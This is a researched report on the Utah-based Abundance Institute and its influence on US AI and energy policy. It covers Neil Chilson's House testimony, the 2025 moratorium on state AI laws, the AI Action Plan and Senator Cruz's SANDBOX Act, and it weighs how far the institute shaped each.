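# The Abundance Institute's congressional testimony and influence in Washington

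## What the Abundance Institute is and how its influence can be judged

The Abundance Institute is a nonprofit organisation in Utah that works on public policy for new technologies, chiefly artificial intelligence and energy. Its staff argue that lawmakers should regulate AI lightly and that Congress should limit what states may do about it. Since 2024 they have made that case to committees of Congress, federal officials and state legislatures. Federal bills, White House documents and state law later included measures similar to some of what they asked for. How much of this the institute brought about is harder to establish, and depends on who its staff are, who pays for their work, and what would count as evidence of influence.

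### Origins and staff

Christopher Koopman, a lawyer by training, founded the institute and is its chief executive. He previously directed the technology policy programme at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University in Virginia. In 2018 he moved to Utah to join the Center for Growth and Opportunity, a research centre at Utah State University, as senior director of strategy and research. He later became its executive director. A University of Utah profile, *Abundance Institute brings optimistic view to U partnership*, credits him with helping to launch the centre, though the centre gave its founding year as 2017, the year before he moved.

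The Abundance Institute was founded in 2024, according to its LinkedIn page. Koopman told the University of Utah that after years of studying technology policy he faced a choice between observing problems and fixing them, and that several colleagues made the same choice. An early copy of the institute's website, from November 2024, lists eleven staff. At least four came from the Utah State centre: Koopman, the AI policy head Neil Chilson, the economist Eli Dourado (who has since left for Astera) and Parker Jeppesen, whom InfluenceWatch lists as the centre's director of external relations. The institute is legally a separate charity with its own tax number, but it took on some of the centre's people, and presumably their ideas and contacts.

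Chilson matters most for AI. According to a biography from the Federalist Society, a conservative and libertarian lawyers' group, Chilson has degrees in law and computer science and moved from a telecommunications law firm to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the agency that polices unfair business practices. At the FTC, Chilson advised Maureen Ohlhausen, then the acting chairman, and became chief technologist. Chilson then held research posts at Stand Together, part of the philanthropic and political network that the industrialist Charles Koch built, and at the Utah State centre before joining the institute. Few witnesses on AI regulation have worked inside a regulator, which probably helps explain why committees call on Chilson.

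Koopman also appears before lawmakers, as do three colleagues. Taylor Barkley is director of public policy. Josh T. Smith leads the work on energy, which overlaps with AI because data centres need so much electricity. The third, Bryce Chinault, is not on the November 2024 list.

In March 2025 the institute gained another university partner, the University of Utah in Salt Lake City (Deseret News, *University of Utah partners with Abundance Institute*, 2025). According to the university's own profile, it contributes credibility, access to researchers who have run into regulatory obstacles, and publicity for fields in which the university might lead. The institute remains independent, and its opinions on AI law are not the university's.

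### The other "abundance"

The Abundance Institute's name can be confused with *Abundance*, a book the journalists Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson published in March 2025 about why American governments find it so hard to get housing, transport and clean energy built. The book's natural audience was a Democratic Party looking for a programme after losing the 2024 election. Before the book came out, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had already described Klein and Thompson in its *Launch Essay* as centre-left writers calling for an "abundance agenda".

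The Utah institute was using its name before the book came out. In *Who is Behind the Growing Abundance Movement?* (2025), an announcement by the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group that opposes corporate influence, director Jeff Hauser made a common criticism that wealthy people and groups with an interest in deregulation had attached themselves to the word "abundance" once the book made it popular. That may be true of some, but it cannot explain how the institute got its name, and the announcement does not mention the institute.

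The institute's agenda partly overlaps with Klein and Thompson's. Both complain about slow permits, and Koopman and Smith have proposed "American Abundance Zones", areas of federal land that officials would clear in advance for energy projects. Deseret News (2025) reported that Thompson described Utah's Republican governor, Spencer Cox, as part of an "Abundance faction" in the party. Cox had appointed Koopman to a state privacy commission in 2021, according to the Center for Growth and Opportunity's staff biography, *Christopher Koopman*. But the institute also wants to limit state AI laws, which is not one of the book's aims, so a politician who praises Klein and Thompson is not by doing so endorsing anything Chilson told Congress.

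### Who pays for it

Only limited information about the institute's finances is public. Civic Intelligence's *Utah Nonprofit Organizations*, a directory of nonprofits and their filings, has one filing for the institute, for 2024, which shows revenue of $7,096,663 and assets of $1,532,853. The low assets relative to revenue suggest that the institute spent most of the money as it came in. Seven million dollars comfortably supports a staff of about a dozen, but it is not a large sum in American politics.

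The source of the money is much less clear. The institute is a 501(c)(3), the ordinary type of tax-exempt charity, and American law lets such charities keep donors' names out of the public copy of their tax returns. The institute asks the public for donations on its Every.org fundraising page, *Abundance Institute*, which lists no donors. It seems unlikely that this page raised most of the seven million dollars, so larger donors probably fund the institute.

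The claim that the technology industry backs the Abundance Institute rests on the word "tech-backed" in a June 2025 Bloomberg Government news report, *AI Titans Flex Clout to Leverage Tax Bill to Override State Laws*, which quotes Chilson on a bill's chances. The reporters, Emily Birnbaum and Oma Seddiq, cited no company, sum or document to support the word. They cover lobbying and may have had good grounds for it, but outsiders cannot check it from the published report.

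The other answer is the Koch network, for which there is more evidence, all of it about people and institutions connected to the institute. Chilson worked at Stand Together. Koopman worked at Mercatus, which has received millions of dollars from a Koch foundation. The Charles Koch Foundation published a warm profile of the Utah State centre that quotes Koopman. The institute's LinkedIn page also lists Derek Johnson, executive director of Stand Together Trust, the network's grant-making arm, among its people, without stating his role. LinkedIn users can appear on such a list by adding an organisation to their own profile, and board members and advisers often do. Stand Together Trust's *Form 990* (2025), its tax return for 2024, lists Johnson as principal officer and reports $132,473,446 in grants for the year, nearly nineteen times the institute's revenue.

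All this, including a former job and a name on LinkedIn, makes a Koch-network grant plausible but does not document one. The donor's tax return could, because a charity that gives an American organisation more than $5,000 has to report the grant in Schedule I.

The same caution applies to the Koch network's work on AI. Dembicki's *The Koch Network Is Pushing Trump to Accelerate AI, Documents Show* describes a campaign by Americans for Prosperity, the political group that Koch created. The group spent more than $157 million to sway voters during the 2024 elections. In March 2025, two of its analysts complained to federal officials about more than 800 state proposals to regulate AI. They were responding to a public request for ideas for the AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's AI strategy, which the White House published that July. The institute answered the same request, but Dembicki's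 article never mentions the institute.

### Hearings and legal terms

Congressional committees hold hearings to gather information, question officials, or build a case for a bill. The party with more seats controls the committee, and its chair sets the subject and invites most of the witnesses, known as majority witnesses. The rules of both chambers also entitle the other party to call minority witnesses, though there is often only one on a panel of four or five. Staff on both sides tend to look for people whose views they already know.

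Each witness files written testimony, which is usually much longer than what they can say in the five minutes or so allowed for speaking. Witnesses put detailed proposals there, so it is the better text to compare with a later bill. Nongovernmental witnesses before the House of Representatives must also disclose certain federal grants and foreign government payments, but they need not name private donors. Many state legislatures let anyone sign up to speak on a bill, so an appearance there is weaker evidence that a legislator wanted to hear from the speaker.

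Preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject, comes up throughout the institute's work. Under the Constitution, a valid federal statute prevails over a state law that conflicts with it. Congress can go further and pass a statute that bars states from legislating in a given area at all. Usually Congress replaces the state rules it removes with a federal rule.

The House version of the moratorium that Congress debated in 2025 would have barred states from enforcing most AI-specific laws for ten years, even if Congress passed no rules of its own. Supporters saw it as a pause that would spare companies fifty sets of requirements. Opponents, including several Republican senators and officials in all fifty states, objected that it would leave people unprotected in the meantime.

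A regulatory sandbox is a programme in which a government waives or changes specific rules for a limited time so that a company can test a product. The company typically has to meet conditions, such as reporting the results. In September 2025, Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, proposed a federal sandbox for AI in a bill called the SANDBOX Act.

### Three tests of influence

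Think tanks and their critics both have an interest in exaggerating how much think tanks change policy. Think tanks make this claim to their donors, and critics often agree, for opposite reasons. Three tests help to distinguish influence on policymakers from mere agreement with them.

**Priority** means that the institute proposed an idea before others did. Establishing it requires dated documents and a narrow definition of the idea. For example, the institute did not invent the regulatory sandbox, since Britain's financial regulator opened one in 2016, but it might have originated a particular design for an AI sandbox.

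One test of influence is whether the adopted text matches the distinctive parts of the institute's proposal. General agreement is very weak evidence, because many others wanted the same outcome. Bloomberg Government's report on the fight over the moratorium listed Meta, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the US Chamber of Commerce and a Microsoft vice president among the supporters. A law that restrained state AI regulation would have pleased all of them. Better evidence would be a feature that the others had not requested, such as an unusual definition, an odd exemption or a run of words identical to the institute's.

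**Credit** is evidence of influence when it comes from someone who had a hand in the decision and specifies who contributed what. The institute's own account of its success does not count, and a senator's thanks at the end of a hearing counts for little. Dembicki's article includes an example about a different person, Dean Ball, then an adviser in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. A National Journal webinar on AI policy described Ball as "intimately involved in the drafting" of the AI Action Plan, so his influence does not have to be inferred from a resemblance between texts.

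The credit test can also miss real influence. The Abundance Institute's (2025) comment on the Action Plan said, as the government asked all respondents to say, that officials could reuse the contents "without attribution". An official could have copied a paragraph and never mentioned it. Phone calls between policy staff and Senate aides leave even less evidence. When officials give no credit, judging influence depends more on how close and how unusual the match is.

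No single test is enough. An idea can come first and have no effect. Two texts can match because both borrowed from a third. Credit can be flattery, or a way for a politician to make a bill look expert-approved. A case that passes all three tests would be strong, and one that passes only priority and match would still be worth taking seriously.

An invitation to testify does not by itself meet any of these tests. A chair who already favours light regulation will invite witnesses who agree, so the invitation may reflect the senator's existing opinion rather than the witness's influence on it. Nor does it show who had the idea first or whether anyone used it. It does show access, which most organisations never get, and the accompanying written testimony can provide the dated proposals needed for the priority and match tests.

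Being on a list of supporters is even weaker evidence of influence. Politicians' offices generally collect endorsements once they have a text, and a name on the list shows that an organisation liked the result. The White House website carried praise for the AI Action Plan from Americans for Prosperity, Chevron, Palantir, Meta, IBM and the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. A month earlier, Heritage had criticised the moratorium that Meta wanted.

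## Testimony before Congress from 2024 to 2026

Representatives of the Abundance Institute, a small and very young organisation, have appeared at no fewer than five House hearings. Neil Chilson spoke at four on technology between March 2024 and June 2026, all chaired by Republicans because their party controlled the House throughout. Josh Smith, the institute's energy specialist, appeared at another on nuclear power, according to the House Oversight Committee's *Hearing Wrap Up Congress Must Act to Advance Nuclear Energy*. Chilson had also testified to the Senate Rules Committee about AI and elections in September 2023, before the institute existed.

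### Biden's executive order, March 2024

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI. Executive orders direct federal agencies and don't require a vote in Congress. Most of this one concerned the agencies' own work, but Section 4.2 placed duties on private companies. Companies that were developing the most powerful general-purpose models, or intended to, had to tell the Commerce Department about their training runs, their security and who held the finished model. They also had to share the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something dangerous. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' locations and computing power.

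A House Oversight subcommittee on cybersecurity and information technology held a hearing on the order on 21 March 2024. The majority's view is clear from the title of the transcript, the House Oversight Committee's *White House Overreach on AI* (2024). Before the witnesses spoke, the chair, Nancy Mace of South Carolina, said that Biden's use of emergency powers to impose the duties on companies appeared to be "quite frankly, illegal", though she welcomed other parts of the order. Chilson testified alongside Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute and Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, two think tanks that also favour light regulation. The Democrats called Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution.

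The legal dispute was about the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law. It allows a president to make manufacturers fill government contracts first and to fund the expansion of industries needed for national defence. The Washington Times (2024) noted in its report on the hearing that Biden had already used the law to increase vaccine production and relieve a shortage of baby formula. Chilson (2024), in *Government Overreach in the Presidential Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*, objected that Section 4.2 would not increase production of any goods, only paperwork.

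He argued that the act could not support the reporting duties, for three reasons. First, it allows a president to spur production in an emergency, but not to supervise an industry on an "ongoing" basis. Second, a general reference to the act cannot replace legislation, which the Constitution leaves to Congress, and Congress was then considering dozens of AI bills. Third, there was no emergency. The United States led the world in AI, and the order itself described AI capabilities as advancing at "rapid speed", which did not suggest a shortage.

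Section 705 of the act complicates this argument. Biden's order did not name the provision it relied on, but Chilson thought Section 705 was the most likely one. The government mostly uses it for "industrial base assessments", which are surveys of whether suppliers can meet defence needs. These surveys also collect information from companies without producing anything, so a demand for documents is not automatically outside the law. Chilson answered that the surveys help officials decide where to expand production, whereas Biden wanted to check the quality of commercial products. This distinction is reasonable, but Chilson left a broader impression at the hearing. When Tim Burchett, a Tennessee Republican, asked whether the government had ever used the act to extract information rather than encourage production, Chilson said he knew of no earlier case.

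Chilson also complained about the order's definition of AI, which came from a 2020 law on research spending. He said it was so broad that it might cover formulas in a complicated spreadsheet. He counted 136 tasks that the order gave agencies, including eleven proposed regulations, and said a broad definition could extend those rules to hospitals, schools and banks. He accepted that Biden could direct how the government itself used AI.

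Turner Lee did not defend the legal basis in detail. She said that the order came out of years of public consultation, that the Defense Production Act applied to only a small part of it, and that clearer expectations would help companies innovate. In her view, Biden had turned to the act because Congress had not legislated. Gerry Connolly of Virginia, the senior Democrat, made that point more forcefully, arguing that when one branch of government fails to act on something urgent, another has to. He said that Congress had passed 31 laws in that session, about half of them to name post offices, and that none of the AI bills Chilson mentioned had become law.

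This argument is quite persuasive as policy but weak on legal authority, because a president gains no new powers under a statute when Congress is idle. William Timmons, a Republican from South Carolina, said much the same. But Connolly was right that Chilson's position of leaving the matter to Congress meant, in practice, that nothing would happen soon. Chilson found that acceptable because he thought existing law on fraud, civil rights and unsafe products already covered most of the harms.

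President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. Twenty state attorneys general had made the same objection as Chilson to the Commerce Department in February 2024, and Mace cited their letter in her opening statement. Thierer and Huddleston also made the objection, so the revocation should not be credited to Chilson's testimony.

The hearing also matters for the later fight over state laws. Thierer asked Congress that day to preempt state and local AI rules, but Chilson did not raise preemption in his written testimony or at the hearing. One Republican, Eric Burlison of Missouri, was unconvinced and asked whether it would be better to let the states experiment with a technology that nobody yet understood.

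### Power for data centres, 1 April 2025

A year later Burlison was chairing the Oversight subcommittee on economic growth and energy policy, and Chilson testified before it at a hearing on electricity. Data centres used about 4.4 per cent of American power in 2023, and the Department of Energy expected their share to reach between 6.7 and 12 per cent by 2028. The other majority witnesses were Josh Levi of the Data Center Coalition, which represents the industry, and Mark Mills of the National Center for Energy Analytics, a think tank. The minority witness was Tyson Slocum of Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group.

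In the House Oversight Committee transcript *America's AI Moonshot* (2025), Chilson argued that the United States had regulated software lightly and led the world in it, while its energy rules delayed almost everything. Two out of three federal environmental impact statements took longer than the two years the law allows. Texas had added 25 gigawatts of generating capacity from 2021 to 2023, almost double what other American grids had added, because it connects new power plants quickly and deals with congestion on the lines afterwards. Chilson wanted Congress to speed up permits, limit lawsuits and get plants onto the grid sooner.

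Beyond electricity, Chilson also asked for protection for AI developers from conflicting state rules and for federal regulatory sandboxes modelled on Utah's. Utah's first sandbox agreement was with ElizaChat, the maker of a mental wellness app for teenagers. Chilson made the sandbox request about five months before Senator Cruz introduced the SANDBOX Act.

Slocum doubted the forecasts. He said that analysts had predicted soaring demand in the early 2000s as the internet spread, but American energy demand then stayed flat for two decades. If utilities build power plants for customers who never arrive, everyone else pays for the plants. Mills reasonably replied that more efficient computers make computing cheaper, so people use far more of it. Slocum accepted that data centres were using more power.

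His point about who pays was harder to answer. Utilities make money by building infrastructure and charging their customers for it, so a utility and a technology company can make a deal that benefits them both but leaves households paying for the infrastructure. Suhas Subramanyam, a Democrat whose Virginia district has more than 200 data centres, said they could add as much as $276 a year to customers' bills within five years. Faster permits would bring power sooner but would not determine who pays for it. Chilson, who had told the subcommittee that others on the panel knew more about energy, did not address the question at the hearing.

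No bill was before the subcommittee. In closing, Burlison recommended a set of energy reforms from a report by another group, the Competitive Enterprise Institute. Even the senior Democrat, Maxwell Frost of Florida, called working on a sandbox exciting, provided that communities "do not get buried in the sand".

### Competition, 2 April 2025

Chilson testified again the next morning, before the House Judiciary subcommittee on antitrust. Joseph Coniglio of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation and Jessica Melugin of the Competitive Enterprise Institute broadly shared his view. The fourth witness was Alvaro Bedoya, a Democratic member of the Federal Trade Commission whom Trump had recently dismissed and who was suing to get his job back.

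Chilson (2025), in *The Vibrant AI Competitive Landscape*, argued that AI has several levels and is not a single market that one company could corner. A phone app may use an OpenAI model that runs in Microsoft's cloud on Nvidia chips. The economics differ at each level. Once a company has trained a model, it can serve one more customer at little extra cost, whereas more chips and data centres always cost more money. The levels also affect one another. For example, a chip shortage gives model developers a reason to design their own chips.

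He then went through the evidence that companies were competing at every level:

- In cloud computing the leader, Amazon, had about 30 per cent of the market, down from 33.
- Eleven developers had built models as capable as OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2024.
- The largest seller of generative AI services to businesses had only 7 per cent of that market.
- The price of access to leading models had fallen by 80 or 90 per cent in a year.

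Nvidia's dominance in chips was the obvious exception. Chilson said the company dominated because it had been first and most innovative, and he pointed out that its rivals were spending billions to catch up.

Chilson argued that the real danger to competition was regulation. He relied on the economist George Stigler, who argued in 1971 that established companies often shape the rules of their industry to keep newcomers out. Even well-meant rules have a fixed cost, which a large company can spread over many more customers than a startup can. State legislators had introduced more than 900 AI bills since January, and Chilson feared that only the largest companies could afford to comply with conflicting state laws.

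Some of these figures are weaker evidence than they seem. A market leader with a 30 per cent share is not a monopolist, but Chilson also described three American giants competing "neck-and-neck" in the cloud business, and he did not give their combined share. The 900 were bills, and most bills in state legislatures never become law. Chilson also acknowledged that some of them were helpful and narrowly targeted. The evidence on models is stronger, because eleven rivals and collapsing prices are hard to reconcile with a market that one company controls.

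Bedoya made the most serious objection (House Judiciary Committee, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). In January 2025 FTC staff had reported on three partnerships in which large cloud companies invested in AI developers, which had to spend much of the money on their investor's cloud services. Bedoya warned that this could give cloud companies a reason to keep scarce computing power for their partners. He quoted an internal document in which one cloud company admitted that it was "unable to serve a growing number of startups" that needed chips to train their models.

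Market shares cannot settle this concern, because a startup might have three cloud companies to choose from and still get too few chips from any of them. Coniglio replied that such worries were "very premature" while competition was so strong, and that the partnerships gave young companies patient investors. He may have been right, but even a single cloud company's admission is at least a reason to keep looking into it. Coniglio did not want antitrust enforcers to stand aside, and he warned against assuming that markets will correct themselves.

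Bedoya also cited a government intervention that he thought had helped, the FTC's lawsuit to stop Nvidia from buying the chip designer Arm. The companies dropped the deal after the FTC sued. Arm was worth $40 billion at the time of the deal and $114 billion on the morning of the hearing. The higher share price makes it difficult to argue that the intervention crippled Arm, but a rise during an AI boom does not prove that competition is healthier.

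The Democratic members tested Chilson less than they might have. Jerrold Nadler of New York and Jamie Raskin of Maryland both said that a few companies controlled AI, but they spent much of their time on Trump's dismissal of the FTC commissioners and Elon Musk's access to government data. Jesús García of Illinois argued that weak enforcement had let social media companies become dominant and that Congress was about to repeat the mistake. Hank Johnson of Georgia recalled that technology executives, including OpenAI's Sam Altman, had asked Congress for regulation in 2023, and asked what had changed. His question was probably meant to embarrass the majority's witnesses, but the executives' request fits their case, because Stigler's theory predicts that large companies will ask for rules that they can afford and their rivals cannot.

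Lou Correa of California was more effective because he first agreed that overregulation could hurt American companies. He then said that cuts to university research, hostility to immigrants and unstable tariffs would hurt them more. Asked whether cutting research funding would damage the supply of future AI talent, Chilson said he was "honestly not sure". Coniglio said the funding was very important.

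Chilson's written testimony ended with six recommendations to Congress, which he had drawn from the institute's comment to the White House the month before:

1. **Preemption.** Override restrictive state AI laws, so that companies face one national set of rules.
2. **Negative liability protections.** Limit the legal risk to developers of general-purpose models when someone else misuses them.
3. **Safe harbours.** Define a minimal set of practices that a company can follow to be confident it is complying with the law.
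4. **A right to compute.** Restrict the government's power to limit access to computing resources.
5. **Split liability.** Separate the responsibility of the company that builds a model from that of the company that deploys it in a product.
6. **Open federal data.** Require agencies to digitise and release datasets that developers can use for training.

Chilson presented all six proposals as help for newcomers. This argument is most convincing for the release of federal data, because large companies already have plenty of their own. It is less convincing for the two liability proposals, which would help startups but also OpenAI and Google, whose models have far more users and therefore far more opportunities for misuse. Chilson also did not explain in this testimony who should compensate a victim when the person who misused the model cannot pay.

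Preemption is the least distinctive item on the list, since Melugin asked for it at the same hearing and Thierer had a year earlier. The right to compute is more unusual, and the institute also brought it to state legislatures. The list doesn't include a federal sandbox, although Chilson had asked for one the day before. He praised Utah's sandbox again when Mark Harris, a North Carolina Republican, asked him which legislative efforts would advance the Trump administration's vision for AI.

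The chair, Scott Fitzgerald of Wisconsin, said in his opening statement that there was "real competition happening at every layer of the AI sector". This closely matched Chilson's thesis, which Fitzgerald may have read in the written testimony or already believed. Within months, Congress was debating the moratorium on state AI laws.

### Open models and China, June 2026

When Chilson next testified, on 30 June 2026, the argument had moved from Biden's rules to Chinese competition. Broadband Breakfast's *Technology Experts Urge Congress to Secure U.S. Dominance in Technology* (2026) reported that the House Energy and Commerce subcommittee on commerce, manufacturing and trade was considering ten bills on technologies from robots to memory chips. The other witnesses were Jason Fiorillo of the robot maker Boston Dynamics, Marty Durbin of the US Chamber of Commerce and Jedidah Isler of the Federation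 of American Scientists.

Chilson's best-documented contribution concerned open-source AI. In this debate the term usually means models whose weights, the numbers learned in training, are free for anyone to download. A company can run such a model on its own machines and adapt it without asking the developer. Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, said that China was dominating this field and asked how it had got ahead. Chilson answered that Chinese developers had focused on open models partly "because they had no alternative", according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *CMT Subcommittee Holds Legislative Hearing on American Economic Competitiveness, Supply Chains* (2026). They could not match the most advanced American models. American companies made excellent models but kept them closed, and Chilson observed that startups and the public could not readily access them, Broadband Breakfast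 reported.

This makes commercial sense, because a company with the best model can charge for it, while a company with the second-best may win more users by giving its model away. But Chilson had changed his emphasis. In April 2025 he cited the "powerful frontier models" of DeepSeek, a Chinese company, as evidence of how competitive AI was. Now he told Congress that the Chinese could not keep up at the frontier. Both statements may be fair, because a model can be behind the best and still be close enough to put pressure on prices. But they lead to different policies, since Congress has little reason to do anything about open Chinese models if they are healthy competition.

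Most of the reported disagreements at the hearing were about other things, including the Trump administration's cuts to research funding and public anxiety about AI. Isler had come to argue for "foundational investments", in the words of the Federation of American Scientists' *CSO Jedidah Isler Testifies on Global Competitiveness* (2026). Her argument was in effect a different answer to Evans's question about how a country gets ahead, and it was similar to the answer Correa had put to Chilson the year before.

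The measures before the subcommittee included a draft of Evans's own Open-Source AI Leadership Act. It would have the Commerce Department find out what stops people from using American open models, work with companies and startups to remove those barriers, and develop policies to help the models compete abroad. The department would also have to assess whether models from "foreign adversaries" are censored, have security flaws, put Americans' data at risk, or could help someone build a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. It would then publish a comparison with American models on cost, capability and use. The subcommittee approved the bill on 1 September 2026 and sent it to the full committee, according to his office's *Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (2026).

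The institute was an early supporter of open models. Chilson and a colleague, Logan Whitehair, defended them in a comment to the Commerce Department in March 2024, more than two years before the hearing. Many others supported them too. Chilson's own 2025 testimony cited both J.D. Vance and Lina Khan, the FTC chair under Biden, as people who saw the benefits of open AI. Evans's draft already existed when Chilson testified about it, so his answers that day cannot have been the source of the bill. Chilson or the institute may have advised Evans privately beforehand, but Evans's announcement of the subcommittee vote mentions neither.

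## Senator Cruz's SANDBOX Act, the state-law moratorium and the White House framework

Chilson and Smith's *Comment on Request for Information* (2025) set out the institute's ideas for the AI Action Plan on 14 March, less than three weeks before Chilson presented six of them to Congress. Its detailed proposals on state laws, federal agencies, liability and electricity can be compared with what the federal government did over the following year.

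### The AI Action Plan

Chilson and Smith wanted the president to act without waiting for Congress. Their main proposal was an "Anti-Patchwork Executive Order" declaring that the country should have a single, light set of AI rules. Federal departments would then explain when a state's AI regulation would make it ineligible for federal money. In their comment, they named the CHIPS Act, which subsidises chip factories, and Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD), a $42.5 billion programme to extend internet access. They also asked the attorney general to support private lawsuits against state AI laws under the dormant Commerce Clause, the doctrine that states may not unduly burden trade with one another even where Congress has passed no law.

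The White House published its plan on 23 July 2025. The two documents overlap in places:

| The institute's request, March 2025 | The AI Action Plan, July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Deny federal money to states with restrictive AI laws | Consider a state's AI rules when awarding discretionary AI funding |
| Create one federal sandbox that coordinates several agencies | Set up sandboxes or "AI Centers of Excellence" around the country, with help from individual regulators |
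| Speed up environmental reviews and open federal land to energy projects | Exempt more data centre work from review and open federal land to data centres |
| Release unstructured federal data, such as text and images | Build better scientific datasets and give secure access to restricted data |
| Rename the AI Safety Institute and return it to ordinary standards work | Already partly done: the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June |
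| Support lawsuits against state AI laws | No equivalent |
| Ask Congress for preemption, a right to compute and limits on developers' liability | No equivalent |

Many others wanted the things that appear in both columns. *Ted Cruz Has a Detailed Plan to Loosen AI Regulations* (Kraus, 2026) notes that Biden had also issued an order to speed up the building of AI data centres. Cruz's office says the plan's sandbox echoed an earlier call by the senator. *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*, Obsolete's critical account of the campaign, reports that OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz all made the same request for preemption in their own responses. The plan did not include the preemption they asked for.

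The funding condition is the most distinctive match, though the plan's version is vaguer and names neither BEAD nor the CHIPS Act. It is almost impossible to establish who suggested it first, because the White House received more than 10,000 responses within a few weeks. By July the idea was well known, since Cruz had just tried it in the Senate. The New Republic's *The Abundance Gang Has a Big AI Problem* calls Dean Ball the plan's author. Dembicki notes that Ball had been a fellow at the Mercatus Center. Koopman once worked there too, but a shared former employer is very weak evidence that Ball used the institute's comment.

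### The moratorium

The moratorium first appeared in May 2025, when the House Energy and Commerce Committee released its part of the Republicans' tax-and-spending bill. The committee had attached it to a provision for upgrading the Commerce Department's computers, according to the R Street Institute's *Love it or hate it, the AI moratorium will be back*. The House passed the full bill by one vote.

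The moratorium was harder to pass in the Senate, where Republicans were using reconciliation, a procedure that lets budget bills pass with a simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes. Under the Byrd Rule, each provision must have a real effect on the budget. Americans for Tax Reform, which supported the moratorium, thought the House version would probably fail that test. In June, Cruz therefore made the ban a condition of federal funding. States could share $500 million in new BEAD funding only if they stopped enforcing most AI laws, and taking the money would also put a state's share of the original $42.5 billion at risk.

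The institute can reasonably claim to have suggested using BEAD before Cruz did. Chilson and Smith had named it as leverage against state AI laws nearly three months earlier, and someone on Cruz's staff may have read their comment. But Cruz also had an obvious reason to choose BEAD on his own. He needed to tie the measure to the budget, and BEAD was a very large programme that his own committee oversaw.

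The idea of a pause came from outside the institute. Adam Thierer, who had testified alongside Chilson in 2024, said he suggested it that year in a paper for R Street. His model was a 1998 law that barred state and local taxes on internet transactions. He said he wrote none of the language before Congress. A lobbyist told Obsolete that the provision came from Andreessen Horowitz. TechNet, a trade group whose members include OpenAI and Google, had asked the White House for a moratorium on state laws about the most advanced models. The institute had asked for preemption in more general terms, with no fixed period.

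Thierer does have ties to the institute, however. He wrote a 2022 paper with Chilson, and in May 2024 the institute published another he wrote with Taylor Barkley and Nirit Weiss-Blatt. This suggests a small circle of people who share ideas, so it is difficult to say exactly who influenced whom. Thierer is the one credited in print for the moratorium itself.

Chilson's visible role was defending the proposal in public. Obsolete called him "one of the loudest supporters of the moratorium", one of the few outside assessments of his role. It also reported that Chilson told Politico the institute received donations from "Silicon Valley and Austin types", which lends some support to Bloomberg's description of the institute as tech-backed.

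When Obsolete's writer asked supporters for examples of state AI laws that contradict one another, Chilson pointed to 57 definitions of AI in state legislation. Different definitions make compliance more expensive, but a company can usually follow the strictest one. The article also criticised the institute's reply to sceptical Republican governors for leaving out the threat to the $42.5 billion, which was the main thing a governor would have to weigh. Montana's BEAD money equalled 22 per cent of its state budget, against 0.3 per cent for New York, so Cruz's offer put much more pressure on a small rural state.

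Opposition to the moratorium came from many sides. The Senate Commerce Committee's *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium* includes the Institute for Family Studies, which feared the measure would threaten state laws against pornographic deepfakes, and the Teamsters union, which called it a disaster for working people. Data & Society, a research group, listed other state efforts at risk, such as limits on landlords' use of algorithms to set rents. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, objected that AI was changing too quickly for a ten-year freeze. Without a federal plan, he wrote, there would be "no ability for states to act, and no national policy as a backstop".

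On 25 June Chilson told Bloomberg Government that the moratorium was not among the ten most controversial things in the bill. "I think this has a real shot," he said. His forecast had some basis, since the Senate's parliamentarian had surprised many lobbyists by ruling that Cruz's version satisfied the Byrd Rule. But the same report quoted four Republican senators with reservations, and the party could lose only three. The Texas Tribune (2025) described a "rare alliance" between Democrats and hardline Republicans.

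Cruz and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, then agreed to cut the moratorium to five years and exempt some laws on child safety and the use of people's likenesses. Critics said the exemptions would not work, and Blackburn abandoned the deal. On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium. Cruz voted for removal, so the count overstates how many senators had opposed the idea all along.

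### The SANDBOX Act

On 10 September 2025 Cruz introduced the SANDBOX Act, which deals with federal regulations rather than state laws. A company would apply to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) to have a rule waived or modified. It would have to show that its product's benefits outweighed foreseeable risks, such as harm to health or unfair trade practices. The agency that enforces the rule would have 90 days to review the application. If the agency neither decided nor asked for more time, OSTP could presume that it did not object (Hendrix and Lennett, 2025, *US Senator Ted Cruz Proposes SANDBOX Act to Waive Federal Regulations*).

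A waiver would last up to two years, and OSTP could renew it four times, for a total of ten years. If an agency refused a waiver, the company could appeal to OSTP, which would have the final say, so the White House could overrule the regulator that knows the rule best. Companies would have to report harmful incidents publicly. Every year, OSTP would send Congress a "special message" recommending which rules to repeal or amend, and Congress could adopt the changes by simple majorities under a fast-track procedure.

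The institute's March comment had described a sandbox with some of the same features. One body would coordinate the agencies, companies would get temporary relief, and the organisers would recommend permanent changes to Congress. But that body would act as an "advocate" and help companies reach agreements with regulators. Chilson and Smith did not propose letting it overrule an agency, presume an agency's consent or send repeals to Congress for a fast vote.

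The institute did not present the general idea of a sandbox as its own. Its proposal cited Utah's AI programme, model legislation from the American Legislative Exchange Council, which drafts bills for conservative state lawmakers, and sandbox designs collected by the Libertas Institute, another Utah think tank. Cruz's staff could have used any of these. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *WTAS*, a collection of endorsements, the institute praised Cruz's bill because it "flips the burden onto regulators". The institute's own proposal had lacked that feature, so it seems to have followed Cruz on the most contentious part of the bill.

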